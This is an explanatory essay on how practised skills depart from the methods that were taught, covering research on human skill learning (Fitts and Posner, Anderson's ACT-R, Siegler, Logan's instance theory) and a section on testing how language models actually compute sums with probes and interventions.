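# How practised skills depart from the method that was taught, in people and in language models

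## What it means to be taught a method and then practise it

Most schools teach column addition for adding long numbers on paper. The pupil writes the numbers one under another with the digits lined up, then adds the rightmost column from top to bottom. The pupil writes the last digit of the total underneath, carries any remaining digits to the next column, and repeats this for each column to the left. For 614 + 438 + 683, the running total in the first column goes 4, 12, 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens come to 13 with the carry, the hundreds to 17, and the answer is 1,735.

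Someone who has done ten thousand column additions writes the same answer as a beginner and can still explain carrying to a child. She is faster, but it is harder to say what else has changed. She may go through the beginner's steps more quickly. She may see that 4, 8 and 3 make 15 without first adding 4 and 8 to get 12. Or she may do something nobody showed her, such as noticing that the 8, the 1 and the carried 1 in the tens column make ten, and adding the 3 last.

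Psychologists have studied such changes for about a century as skill acquisition. Researchers now ask a similar question about language models, AI systems whose training text contains the same textbook methods that children learn. Three terms apply to both people and models. The *taught method* is the sequence of steps stated in an instruction, a textbook or a demonstration. The *executed procedure* consists of the steps a person or model actually goes through to produce an answer. *Drift* is a change during practice or training after which the executed procedure differs from the taught method in its steps, not only its speed.

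### The stages of Fitts and Posner

Accounts of skill learning usually start with the psychologist Paul Fitts, who divided it into three stages in 1964. A 1967 book by Fitts and Michael Posner made the three stages widely known.

In the *cognitive* stage, the learner is working out what to do. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a learner who can perform the skill only crudely and often rehearses the instructions in words while doing so. According to *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals* (Wulf), people learning a movement perform it slowly, abruptly and inconsistently, try many strategies, and pay close attention to each step. Learners sometimes talk to themselves, aloud or silently, so the psychologist Adams called this the verbal stage.

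In the *associative* stage, the learner gradually finds and removes the errors in that first understanding and stops talking through the steps. A pupil who at first murmurs "four and eight is twelve, and three is fifteen, carry the one" no longer does so after several hundred sums. Movements become more reliable and efficient, and some parts of them no longer need attention. By the *autonomous* stage, the performance is accurate and consistent and needs little or no attention, though it may keep improving slowly as long as practice continues.

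Coker, writing for practitioners, warns that each stage blends into the next, and that a footballer can be highly skilled at dribbling while still a novice at heading the ball. The scheme also had less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. *C-SMB 2.0*, a review of research on learned sequences of key presses, calls it a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements. The review adds a mode before the three stages, lasting for the first ten or twenty trials, in which people react to each signal as it comes.

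A bigger difficulty for the question of drift is that the stages describe how performance looks from outside. A pupil who stops murmuring may be running through the same steps too quickly to put into words, or she may be skipping some of them, and an observer can't tell which from her silence.

### Declarative and procedural knowledge

In the paper, Anderson tried to explain the underlying process by distinguishing two ways of holding knowledge. *Declarative knowledge* is held as facts that a person can state, such as "if a column comes to more than nine, carry". *Procedural knowledge* is held as the ability to do something, whether or not the person can state it.

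Anderson represents procedural knowledge as *production rules*. These are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is in working memory, the small stock of information a person has in mind at the moment. His version of column addition has twelve rules. One applies when the goal is to work down a column, the last row is done and the running total has more than one digit. It writes the last digit, carries the rest and marks the column as finished. For 614 + 438 + 683, the rules fire nine times from the start of the problem to writing the 5 and carrying the 1. The fact that 4 + 8 = 12 has an effect only when a rule looks it up and uses it.

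Anderson's central claim about learning is that a person who has just received instruction has only facts about the skill. The learner applies those facts one at a time, using general-purpose rules for following directions. This is slow, and learners murmur to themselves because they have to keep the facts in mind to apply them. Practice then builds task-specific rules through a process he calls knowledge compilation. A similar account is now the standard description of skill learning. For example, *Cognitive & motor skill transfer across speeds*, a video game study, introduces the subject as a shift from declarative knowledge based on verbal instructions to procedural knowledge.

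If that picture is roughly right, what a learner says and what they do could come to differ. Practice changes the rules that guide the learner's actions, but building a new rule does not require losing the old fact. The learner can still recite the fact while the rules go on changing.

### Faster, merged or different

Practice can make each step faster without changing the steps. The adder still goes through the running totals 4, 12 and 15, writes 5 and carries 1, but she does it much faster. Her executed procedure is still the taught method, so no drift has occurred.

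Practice can also merge steps. The adder sees 4, 8 and 3 and gets 15 without first reaching 12. This is a borderline case. She still works column by column from right to left, and still carries, so the taught method remains a fair description of what she does, though a less detailed one. But if asked what her running total was after the second digit, she might have no honest answer, because she didn't have a total at that point.

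Practice can also replace the steps with different ones, and only this kind of change is drift in the full sense. Picking out digits that make ten is a different procedure from adding downwards, because it takes the digits in a different order and produces different subtotals. Starting with the hundreds would also be a different procedure, as would recalling the answer from the last time the same sum came up.

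Drift from a taught method is fairly easy to explain, since people find better ways of doing things and often say so. It is stranger when a person does one thing and describes another. Showing that this has happened requires three conditions: the person can state the taught method, they once carried it out, and they now do something else while still giving the same statement.

Evidence that the person once carried out the taught method is the evidence most easily left out. Anderson watched three high-school students who had just read a textbook's page on two-column proofs, in which each line of a geometrical argument needs a written reason. The textbook assumed that students would cite a rule only after checking that its conditions held. Two of the three did not check. They considered a line justified if it looked like the rule's conclusion, and one defended an equation by the substitution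 principle because that principle yields an equality. An observer who met these students after a year of practice might well conclude that experience had led them to stop checking, when they had never checked. Anderson also notes that mathematics textbooks seldom spell out a procedure, so the "taught method" is sometimes partly the observer's reconstruction.

A study of four- and five-year-olds comes nearer to meeting all three conditions. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports this work, which Siegler did with Eric Jenkins. The children showed no sign of knowing that they could add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, that means starting at 6 and counting "7, 8, 9" instead of counting from one to nine. The experimenters gave the children seven problems a day for about thirty sessions, asked after each problem how they had solved it, and recorded everything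 on video. Seven of the nine children discovered the shorter method. Some knew they had found something new and more efficient. Others were unaware of doing anything different, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

This observation concerns some of nine children, and they already knew how to count from one before the experimenters taught them anything. Still, it shows what good evidence for the pattern looks like, because the sound of the children's counting showed what they did independently of their own account of it.

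### Why speed does not settle it

Adults add small numbers silently, so researchers have mostly had to infer their method from how long they take. If someone adds by counting up from the larger number, the time to answer should follow a straight line, T = a + b × m, where m is the smaller number, b is the time for one count, and a is the time to read the problem and give the answer. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts Groen and Parkman's classic result that b was about 410 milliseconds in first graders, a believable pace for a child counting, but about 20 milliseconds in adults. Groen and Parkman thought the adult rate, fifty numbers a second, was too fast for counting, and proposed that adults recall the answers from memory.

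On this reading, adults have drifted away from counting, but the same 20 milliseconds allows another reading. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the possibility that adults do count, by a procedure so practised that it has become fast and automatic. They were answering Chen and Campbell, who had reviewed the evidence for automatic counting and found no reason to abandon the memory account. Part of the disagreement is over which problems belong in the analysis. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* describes what the counting might turn into, a rapid mental scan along a sequence of numbers. An adult who adds in that way is doing what the six-year-old does, about twenty times faster. Practice would then have only sped up the method, although textbooks use this example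 to illustrate a change of method.

A third way to get the number is to average two procedures. Suppose an adult recalls the answer on 95 trials out of 100, with no effect of problem size, and on the other five counts at the children's rate of 410 milliseconds a step. The average slope is then 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds a step, although the adult never counts that fast.

Something like this did happen in the research on children. For about fifteen years, Siegler writes, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, because average solution times fitted the straight line so well. When he timed children and also asked them after each problem what they had done, the averaged times fitted as before. Yet the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials, and most of them described at least three different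 approaches. He then split the times according to what each child had said. On the trials where children reported counting up, the line accounted for 86% of the variation in times. On trials where they reported anything else, it never accounted for as much as 40%. The children's reports had picked out a real difference that the averages had covered up. (These are the same sort of reports that went wrong for some of the children in the video study, so verbal reports are neither worthless nor safe.)

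For the same reason, researchers still disagree about why adults get faster with practice. According to UC Irvine's *Phases of Learning* (2017), a summary of research by Caitlin Tenison, theories differ on how much of the gain comes from a change in mental processes and how much from the same processes running more efficiently. Tenison and Anderson write in *From computation to automization* that the question is hard to settle because quick processes are difficult to tell apart. They propose using magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, while people solve a repeated set of problems.

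Their work also redefines the old stages. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes the model as one in which people first compute the answer, later retrieve it from memory, and finally make an automatic manual response to a problem they recognise. On this account, anyone who leaves the cognitive stage has by definition drifted from the taught method. In Anderson's 1982 paper, the same transition converted stated facts into rules, which could leave the order of the steps intact. Because the two accounts differ, we learn very little about what a learner now does from being told that she has reached the autonomous stage.

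### The same question for a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it on passages of text. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. The passages include descriptions of column addition, worked examples of it and many bare sums with their answers. The network is trained to predict all of them, but it doesn't have to use the described method to get the sums right, so a model may be able to state a method that it has never carried out.

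*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand sums. It is the closest thing a model has to practice, because a model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. Researchers can keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and give both versions the same problems, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. For a sum, they might write one line per column. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a written carry can contribute to the result. But the network also computes in its *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and the text doesn't show that computation. The model could therefore write a line for each column and still reach the total another way. Experiments are needed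 to find out how a given network adds. Timing it helps little, because a standard network does about the same amount of computation per token whether the sum is easy or hard.

Researchers can look inside a network with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a given quantity from the activations. To test for carrying, they run the network on thousands of sums, record the activations, and label each sum by whether its last column produces a carry. They then train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. An elaborate probe could also compute the carry from the digits, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

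To find out whether the network uses the carry, the researcher has to interfere with it. The sum 614 + 438 = 1,052 has a carry from the ones column, and 614 + 433 = 1,047 has none. In an *intervention*, the researcher copies the activations that seem to hold the carry from the run on the first sum into the run on the second. If the network relies on them, the tens digit should go up by one and the ones digit should stay the same, changing the answer from 1,047 to 1,057. If the answer stays at 1,047, the network probably doesn't use those activations to carry, although it might hold the same information elsewhere. If the answer changes to an unrelated number, the intervention may only have disrupted the network's calculation.

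## How instructions become automatic rules in the ACT-R theory

Anderson's account of practice grew into ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of the mind in the form of a computer program. Psychologists give the program a task, let it practise, and compare its speed and errors with people's. Because the program runs in definite steps, the theory is specific about how practice changes a taught method, though it may not be right about people.

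### Following instructions with general rules

Anderson uses the geometry lesson on two-column proofs to show how a beginner can use general-purpose rules to apply the facts she has stored. The textbook lists four kinds of reason that a student may write beside a line: a given, a definition, a postulate or a theorem. The student stores this list as facts. She also has very general rules from other schoolwork, none of them about geometry. One applies to any list of problems and sets the goal of doing the first. Another applies to any list of methods and sets the goal of trying the first. For the first line of the proof, these rules lead her to try "given", so she looks through the givens, finds the line there and writes "given" beside it. For the second line, "given" fails, so she moves on to definitions.

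Anderson thought it was safer to store instructions as facts first, because a new rule controls behaviour directly and a bad one could do a lot of damage. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has already happened. A child who learned this as a rule would never try to achieve anything again. If the child stored it as a fact, she could notice that it was false and ignore it.

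Following instructions stored as facts is slow. Anderson recorded a student using the side-angle-side postulate, by which two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student went back to the wording several times, matched it to the diagram piece by piece, and lost track of things he had already worked out. Four problems later, he recognised almost at once that the postulate applied, and he didn't recite it. Anderson took this as evidence that the student no longer brought the wording into working memory. The evidence comes from only one student, who may have been silent for other reasons, but it illustrates the change that the theory is meant to explain.

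### Merging rules and building in the facts

Knowledge compilation consists of two processes. *Composition* takes rules that fire one after another and merges them into a single rule that does the same work. *Proceduralization* builds a fact into a rule, so that the learner no longer has to recall it. Anderson's example is dialling a telephone number. The caller starts with two rules that work for any number:

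- IF the goal is to dial a number, and its first digit is A, THEN dial A.
- IF the goal is to dial a number, you have just dialled A, and B comes after A, THEN dial B.

These two rules fire in sequence, so composition merges them:

- IF the goal is to dial a number, its first digit is A, and B comes after A, THEN dial A and then B.

One step now does the work of two. But the caller still has to recall the number and keep it in mind, because the rule's conditions refer to its digits. Suppose that she often rings Mary, whose number is 432-2815. Proceduralization fills in Mary's digits and deletes the conditions that required the caller to recall them:

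- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

Both processes continue with the remaining digits until a single rule covers the whole number:

- IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

The last rule is fast and leaves working memory free for another task, but it only works for ringing Mary. The caller still has the two original rules for ringing anyone else.

Anderson puts two limits on composition. All of a rule's conditions must fit in working memory at once, so rules can't grow indefinitely. He also proposes that two rules merge only if one sets a goal that the other carries out. Otherwise, a child who heard the teacher's footsteps while doing a sum would form a useless rule linking footsteps to adding digits.

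### Which subtotals disappear

Anderson composes only one pair of his addition rules in the paper, but the process is easy to take further. In the first column of 614 + 438 + 683, the running total is 4 after the top digit. One rule then sets the goal of adding the 8, and another looks up 4 + 8 and makes 12 the new running total. If these two rules merge, the separate goal of adding the 8 disappears, but the running total still becomes 12.

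A further merger would produce a rule that takes in the 8 and the 3 in one step, moving the running total from 4 to 15. The running total would never be 12, but the adder would still have to recall that 4 + 8 = 12 and 12 + 3 = 15, because both facts are in the rule's conditions. Proceduralization would remove those facts, leaving a rule for one particular column: if the digits are 4, 8 and 3, write 5 and carry 1. An adder with this rule would reach the answer without going through 12 or 15.

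The 5 and the carried 1 remain, because the 5 has to be written down and the 1 changes the next column. A rule could remove the carry only if it covered two columns at once. So the theory predicts that practice will remove the subtotals within a column long before it removes carrying.

### Tuning the rules

The stage after compilation, which Anderson calls *tuning*, changes when a rule applies. *Generalization* compares two rules and keeps what they share. In one of his examples, a child learning to talk has a rule for saying "my coat" and another for saying "my ball". From these she forms a rule for saying "my" before the name of any object that belongs to her.

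*Discrimination* instead makes a rule narrower. A child who adds "-s" to every verb will be wrong when the subject is plural. If she learns that she made a mistake, the process compares that case with one where the rule worked, picks a difference between them at random, and adds it to the rule as a condition. It may pick an irrelevant difference, such as whether the object of the sentence is plural.

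Generalization and discrimination both produce errors, so the theory also includes *strengthening*. In Anderson's program, a new rule starts with a strength of 0.1 and gains 0.025 each time it applies. Negative feedback reduces strength by a multiplicative factor of 0.25, so a single failure can erase a well-established rule's gains from many successes. Old rules stay in the system and compete with new ones, and stronger rules fire sooner.

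Strengthening makes each step quicker, while composition reduces the number of steps. Neves and Anderson tried to measure these two effects separately in an experiment that Anderson describes in the paper. They invented a system of logic and had three people justify the lines of its proofs. The participants could see only the current line and had to ask the computer for any earlier line, given or postulate they wanted to see. The experimenters counted these requests as steps. The first proof took about 25 minutes, but after 90 proofs the participants often needed less than two minutes.

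Both measures followed a *power law*, meaning that each was proportional to the number of proofs done, raised to a negative power. The exponent was −0.346 for the number of requests and −0.198 for the time between them. These exponents imply that by the 90th proof, participants made about a fifth as many requests as on the first, with about two-fifths as much time between them. This is good evidence that the participants did more than speed up, but weaker evidence for composition, because someone who has learned the nine postulates by heart no longer needs to ask for them, even if her reasoning hasn't changed.

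### One memory retrieval per rule

Anderson later dropped this version of compilation. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation* (2003), say this was because there was little evidence for it and because it gave the program too many chances to learn faulty rules, some of which sent the program into endless loops or made it stop too early. They describe a replacement called *production compilation*, which does composition and proceduralization in one operation. Its main restriction is that a rule may retrieve at most one fact from memory.

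They illustrate the restriction by adding three numbers. One rule asks memory for the sum of the first two numbers. When that sum arrives, another rule asks for the sum of it and the third number. A final rule gives the answer. The 1982 mechanism could merge all three into a general rule that adds any three numbers in one step, which people can't do even after a lot of practice. (The merged rule for going from 4 to 15 has the same fault, since it requires two remembered sums at once.) Under the new restriction, two rules can merge only if the fact that passes between them becomes part of the new rule. For 1 + 2 + 3, the possible mergers are:

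- IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, THEN ask memory for 3 plus the third number.
- IF the goal is to add three numbers, the third is 3, and memory has supplied 3 as the sum of the first two, THEN answer 6.
- IF the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, THEN answer 6.

The first rule lets the adder skip looking up 1 + 2, the second lets her skip looking up 3 + 3, and the last lets her skip both. Each new rule is narrower than the ones it came from, so it is useful only for problems that come up often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn the sum of 1, 2 and 3 this way, but not the sum of 9, 3 and 4. There are a thousand possible columns of three digits, even without counting carries, so an experienced adder might recall the totals of some familiar columns immediately and work through the rest as she learned to at school.

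Taatgen and Lee tested the mechanism on a simplified air traffic control game. Planes wait in twelve positions on three levels, and players use only four keys to move them down and land them on four runways. Planes can land only from the lowest level, on a free runway that suits the wind, and the weather determines how long a runway each type of plane needs. Players gain 50 points for landing a plane, lose 10 for breaking a rule, and lose 100 for letting a plane run out of fuel.

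The program began with the instructions stored as facts, and with general rules such as "fetch the next instruction" and "look at the place the instruction names". To land a plane, it had to recall the instruction to look at the lowest level, and then recall that this level was at the bottom left of the screen. After practice, a single rule moved its eyes to the bottom left whenever there was a plane to land.

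Taatgen and Lee compared the program with 65 students over ten sessions of ten minutes. For the number of planes landed, r² was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two learning curves had exactly the same shape. For individual keystrokes during a landing, it was 0.87. The program started out better than the students because it had complete instructions and the location of everything on the screen. It was also much slower at moving planes between levels. Taatgen and Lee attributed this to having given it only one strategy, whereas the students used several and changed them along the way. The fit suggests that compilation can account for much of the speed-up, but it is weaker evidence that the students followed the same steps as the program.

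### How a new rule takes over

People take many trials to become fast, so a compiled rule can't immediately replace its parents, the rules it came from. *Modeling Parallelization and Flexibility Improvements in Skill Acquisition* (Taatgen, 2005) describes how ACT-R phased in new rules at that time. Every rule has a *utility*, an estimate based on the chance of reaching the goal when the rule fires and the time it takes. Utility is measured in seconds, so a rule that saves a tenth of a second has a utility 0.1 higher.

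A new rule's utility U combines a value I that it inherits from its parent with the average result E of its own uses:

U = (w × I + n × E) / (w + n)

Here n is the number of times the rule has fired, and w is a fixed weight, normally 10. The inherited value starts at −20, so low that the rule has practically no chance against its parent. But each time the instructed route runs again, compilation creates the same rule again, and the inherited value moves some of the way towards the parent's utility:

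new I = old I + α × (parent's utility − old I)

The constant α sets the size of the move. ACT-R then picks the rule with the highest utility after adding some random noise. The usual formula for the chance that a new rule beats an old one is

P(new) = e^(U_new/τ) / (e^(U_new/τ) + e^(U_old/τ))

where τ is larger when there is more noise.

In Taatgen's example, the parent rule has a utility of 10, and the new rule's true utility is 10.1 because it saves 100 milliseconds. The table shows this case with α = 0.05 and a noise level of τ = 0.034. The inherited value is held at 9.90 once the new rule begins to fire, to keep the arithmetic simple.

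| State of the new rule | Utility | Chance of firing |
|---|---|---|
| Just created | −20 | practically none |
| After 50 re-creations | 7.69 | practically none |
| After 100 re-creations | 9.82 | 0.5% |
| After 111 re-creations | 9.90 | 5% |
| After 10 uses of its own | 10.00 | 50% |
| After 30 uses of its own | 10.05 | 81% |
| After very long use | about 10.1 | 95% |

For about the first hundred trials, the learner follows the instructions exactly as before, and her behaviour doesn't show that a competing rule is getting stronger. In Taatgen's calculation, she starts to use the new rule occasionally after about 100 opportunities and uses it about 95% of the time after about 150. The parent rule never disappears, so even an expert will sometimes go back to the instructed method. An observer who saw one of those trials could wrongly conclude that the expert still works as she was taught.

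### Does compilation cause drift?

Compilation alone gives no reason to expect a skill to drift from the taught method. In Taatgen's short overview *Production Compilation: A versatile cognitive mechanism*, a compiled rule performs the same function as the two rules it came from. Anderson likewise holds that compilation doesn't change what the system does, apart from possible changes in which rule takes precedence. Compiled rules are built from what the learner did, so a learner who followed the taught method ends up with a faster version of it that has fewer separate steps.

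The same holds if she never followed the taught method, as with the geometry students who cited rules without checking their conditions. On the early lines of the proof, their faulty understanding led them to the right answers. Compilation works on sequences that succeed, so without correction it would have made their shortcut fast and fluent too.

So if the theory is right, real departures must come from what happens around compilation. For example, a rule built from ordinary cases may be used in an unusual one. In Anderson's example of a procedure that includes pulling a lever, a beginner who is still following stored instructions can stop before that step and ask whether it would do any harm this time. After full compilation, the lever is part of a ready-made sequence that has lost many such checks, though nobody would notice on a normal day. Anderson suggests that compilation is gradual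 so that the learner can still catch a missing check while she is partly following the instructions. He cites the folk wisdom that pilots make most of their errors at an intermediate stage of learning.

Competition between rules can also cause people to depart from the method they were taught. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins reported what he called the *Einstellung* effect, from the German for a mental set. In one version, students solved a series of geometry problems by proving two triangles congruent. They then got a problem with a much shorter solution, based on the fact that opposite angles are equal where two lines cross. Most kept proving triangles congruent, while students without the earlier practice were much more likely to find the short proof.

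Anderson explains this by the way ACT chooses between rules. ACT normally applies the rule with more specific conditions, which at first is the rule for the short proof. Composition then merges the steps of the long proof into one rule with many conditions. Neither rule is now more specific than the other, so ACT applies the stronger one, which is the rule for the long proof because recent practice has strengthened it. Half a dozen problems are enough to produce the effect. The case is useful because it shows practice leading people to a worse method, whereas people usually think of drift as taking a shortcut.

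In the air traffic game, players can copy a past success instead of following the instructions. A player who once landed a DC-10 on the short runway may recall that and do the same with the next DC-10. Compilation turns this into a rule that DC-10s go on the short runway, which contradicts the official rules because they allow it only in some weather. Taatgen and Lee blame the strategy of copying past successes, since compilation only made it automatic. That seems right, but a player who started by following the instructions has still drifted away from them.

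Speed by itself can change what a person does. Taatgen and Lee's program began by taking one plane from the queue, landing it and then fetching the next. After practice it kept the lowest level stocked with waiting planes and gave priority to landing them. Students show the same change. In the program, it came from greater speed, without new instructions or the discovery of a better strategy. At first the program was so slow that a runway was always free by the time it had fetched a plane. When it became faster, it fetched planes more quickly than the runways could take them, so they piled up on the lowest level.

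Taatgen's 2005 paper deals with reordering more directly, using the example of making tea. The instructions are to fill the kettle, boil the water, put leaves in the pot, and pour. Someone who recalls one instruction at a time will wait for the water to boil before thinking of the leaves. With experience, most people put the leaves in while the water heats.

He modelled this with a radar task in which people have to find an unidentified plane on a screen and click on it. Finding the plane is work for the eyes. Clicking on it means moving a hand to the mouse, moving the pointer and pressing the button. In the instructed order, all of the hand's work comes after the search. But one of the rules that the program compiles is:

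- IF the goal is to find and click on a plane, and the hand is not on the mouse, THEN move the hand to the mouse.

This rule does not require the program to have found a plane, so it can fire while the eyes are still searching. The program then carries out the same steps as before, but in an order it was not taught.

Whether this happens depends on how the learner stored the instructions. In the air traffic program, each instruction is tied to the one before it. One of its compiled rules fires only after step 3 of a landing; it presses Enter, moves the eyes towards the wind display and records that step 5 is complete. Steps 4 and 5 now happen together, but they can't move to another place in the sequence. In the radar program, Taatgen linked the instructions only loosely and let events on the screen trigger them. He argues that people do the same, keeping track of their place in a task only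 as far as they have to. By his own account, the new program matched the number of planes identified and the average times no better than an earlier program with a strict order, so he relies on finer details, such as experienced players having a hand on the mouse before they need it.

None of these changes requires the learner to forget the instructions. Anderson mentions that some people forget a telephone number and can then recover it only by dialling it, but he thinks they probably stopped using the fact and forgot it in the ordinary way. Taatgen's overview adds that people can consciously inspect facts but not production rules. If so, a controller explaining how she lands a plane can recall the instructions but has no direct access to the rules that now control her eyes and hands, and she would give the textbook account in good faith. This limit on inspection is an assumption of the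 theory, though, not a finding about what people can report.

### Practice in one direction

The best-known test of whether practice produces rules relies on rules running only one way, from IF to THEN. In the programming language LISP, the function `car` returns the first item of a list. A programmer can use that fact to work out what a piece of code will do, or to write code that fetches a first item. If practice builds rules, someone who has only read code should have no practised rule for writing it, but if practice only makes the fact easier to recall, reading code should also help them write it.

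Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, tested this with made-up sports timetables. Participants memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They learned only afterwards that each fact was an example of a rule. For skydiving, the second session always came two days later and one hour earlier than the first. They then saw one of the two times and had to work out the other. For some sports they practised going from the first session to the second, and for others from the second to the first. As the days went by, the experimenters tested more and more of the rules in both directions. Anderson and Fincham (1994) had found that people were faster and more accurate in the practised direction after 40 or more trials.

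In the first experiment, 28 students practised for four days. On the last day, direction made practically no difference (−0.04 seconds) for rules they had used in both directions since the first or second day. For rules they had used in only one direction until the third or fourth day, answers in the unpractised direction took 0.39 seconds longer and the error rate was 2.8 percentage points higher. The second experiment ran for five days with 22 students and twice as many trials a day. The difference between directions appeared around the third day, after about 64 trials of each rule. On the fifth day, answers took an average of 6.40 seconds in the practised direction and 6.72 seconds in the other. The difference was 0.60 seconds for the rules the students had most recently begun to reverse.

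These differences are reliable but small. Even 0.60 seconds is less than a tenth of the time an answer took, so most of what people gained from practice carried over to the other direction. Anderson and colleagues can explain this transfer, because a person without a suitable rule can still use the stated fact. They also mention that Pennington, Nicolich and Rahm replicated the LISP asymmetry and found some transfer in the reverse direction.

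The main rival explanation is that people remember particular answers. If someone recalls the whole fact about skydiving on Saturday and Monday, she can give either day. Rabinowitz and Goldberg had found roughly this with alphabet sums. People who practised a small set of sums such as D + 3 = G were also quick at reverse problems such as G − 3. Anderson and colleagues therefore included both repeated and new problems.

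On the last day of the second experiment, people solved repeated problems faster than new ones, in 6.33 seconds against 6.80, so they were remembering some answers. But remembered answers should work equally well in both directions, and the asymmetry in that experiment was about the same for repeated problems as for new ones. In a third experiment, with 45 participants and more repetition, the asymmetry for repeated problems shrank clearly in the errors but not reliably in the times. Anderson and colleagues concluded that people use a mixture of four methods, in proportions that change with practice. They reason from the original example, apply a rule they could state, use a production rule, or recall an earlier answer.

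People might also recall examples more easily in the direction they have practised. Anderson and Fincham found little sign of that in 1994, and it wouldn't explain an asymmetry on new problems, where there is no answer to recall. A harder objection to answer is that people might reword the rule. Anderson and colleagues assume that "two days later and one hour earlier" is equally easy to use in both directions, but someone who always works backwards might restate it to herself as "two days earlier and one hour later" and become quick at recalling that version. The experiments don't clearly exclude this possibility, which would produce the same asymmetry without any production rule.

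After each problem, the experimenters also asked 15 of the students in the first experiment whether they had used an example or a rule. Most answers were "rule" from the first day, before there was any asymmetry, so the students probably meant a rule they could state. One student reported using examples on every trial, one never did, and three did so on fewer than 5% of trials on every day. Anderson and colleagues found these extremes implausible and stopped asking in the later experiments.

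Even if production rules cause the asymmetry, it is evidence for compilation, not drift. A student who has compiled the skydiving rule still adds two days and subtracts an hour, but no longer has to recall that this is the rule for skydiving. The memory test at the end of the second experiment is better evidence of what happens to explanations. On the fifth day, the students could not recall 37.2% of the examples from which they had learned the rules, although their error rate on the problems was only 3.0%. Those who remembered fewer examples did not do reliably worse on the problems. Compilation may leave the original facts in place, but people still forget facts they have stopped using. A schoolteacher who explains carrying every year will remember the explanation, while an accountant who adds but never explains it might forget.

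## How remembered answers replace the taught steps

An accountant who has often added the digits 4, 8 and 3 in a column may remember that they make 15 and have no compiled rule for adding them. Production compilation builds rules from the steps a learner went through, but a remembered answer is only the result, so it would be the same whatever method first produced it.

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) argues that automatic performance consists of remembering answers to past problems. A beginner has a general method, usually the taught one, which works for every problem of its kind. Each time she uses it, she also stores the problem with its answer. When the same problem returns, she can work through the method again or answer by *instance retrieval*, which means recalling a past case. With enough stored cases, she can rely on memory alone.

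The theory makes strong assumptions about memory. Paying attention to a problem is enough both to store it, whether or not the person means to learn it, and to call up what she has stored about it before. Each encounter leaves its own *trace*, a record of her goal, the problem, how she interpreted it and what she answered. Someone who has met 4 + 8 + 3 a hundred times has a hundred separate traces of it rather than one strong memory.

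In this theory, practice only adds memory traces, leaving the method and the way memory works unchanged. The practised person no longer goes through the taught steps, so this is drift in the full sense. Because the method itself hasn't changed, it is unsurprising that she could still demonstrate those steps. Logan points out that adults can still add by counting if they want to.

### Why more traces give faster answers

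Logan treats each trial as a race. The person starts on the taught steps and, at the same moment, starts retrieving every memory trace of the problem. The answer comes from whichever finishes first, the steps or any one of the traces. Sixteen people looking for the same book will probably find it sooner than one person would, and the fastest of sixteen traces will likewise usually be retrieved sooner than a lone trace.

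To work out how much sooner, suppose that the time to retrieve a trace follows a Weibull distribution. This is a flexible curve that can have the long right-hand tail typical of response times. The chance that one trace takes longer than a time t is

P(one trace takes longer than t) = e^(−(t/a)^c)

where a sets the scale and c sets the shape. If the traces are independent, the chance that all n of them take longer than t is that chance multiplied by itself n times:

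P(all n traces take longer than t) = e^(−n × (t/a)^c)

This is the same formula with a replaced by a × n^(−1/c). The fastest of n traces therefore has a distribution of the same shape, squeezed towards zero. Its mean and standard deviation both shrink in proportion to n^(−1/c), which is a power law.

With c = 2, quadrupling the number of traces halves the retrieval time. In the table's example, retrieving a single trace takes 2,000 milliseconds on average, and the taught steps always take 1,500.

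| Traces stored | Mean time of the fastest trace | Standard deviation | Chance that the taught steps finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 ms | 1,045 ms | 64% |
| 4 | 1,000 ms | 523 ms | 17% |
| 16 | 500 ms | 261 ms | under 0.1% |

The first three extra traces save a second, and the next twelve save only half a second. Practice usually follows this pattern of large early gains and small later ones. Logan showed that the power law holds at least approximately for a much wider class of distributions if n is large enough. He also predicted that the standard deviation should fall with the same exponent as the mean, which he said no other theory of skill had predicted.

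Once memory wins the race on most trials, the time the taught steps would have taken has little effect on how long a person takes to answer. In Logan's simulations, the slowest taught method took 97 milliseconds longer than the fastest on the first presentation, but only 15 milliseconds longer by the 32nd. In a counting task, the number of counts should therefore stop affecting the response time, which helps show whether a person is still counting or is remembering the answer.

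### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan wanted a task in which adults would start out like children learning to add. He asked people to check equations such as A + 2 = C, which is true because C comes two letters after A. People said they counted through the alphabet, and their response times were consistent with this. Answers in this task typically take about one second, plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter counted.

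Each participant practised with ten letters from one half of the alphabet, combined with the numbers 2 to 5. The 80 equations, half of them false, each came up 72 times over twelve sessions. By the end, the extra time for each additional count was close to zero, so A + 5 took hardly longer than A + 2.

A flat line like this could mean that people had stopped counting or that they had learned to count extremely fast. To find out which, the experimenters ran a thirteenth session with the other half of the alphabet. If people had learned to count faster, they should have been able to do so with any letters. Instead, they slowed down substantially, and each count again took about 400 milliseconds. Logan concluded that they had learned particular answers and could still use the old method when they needed it.

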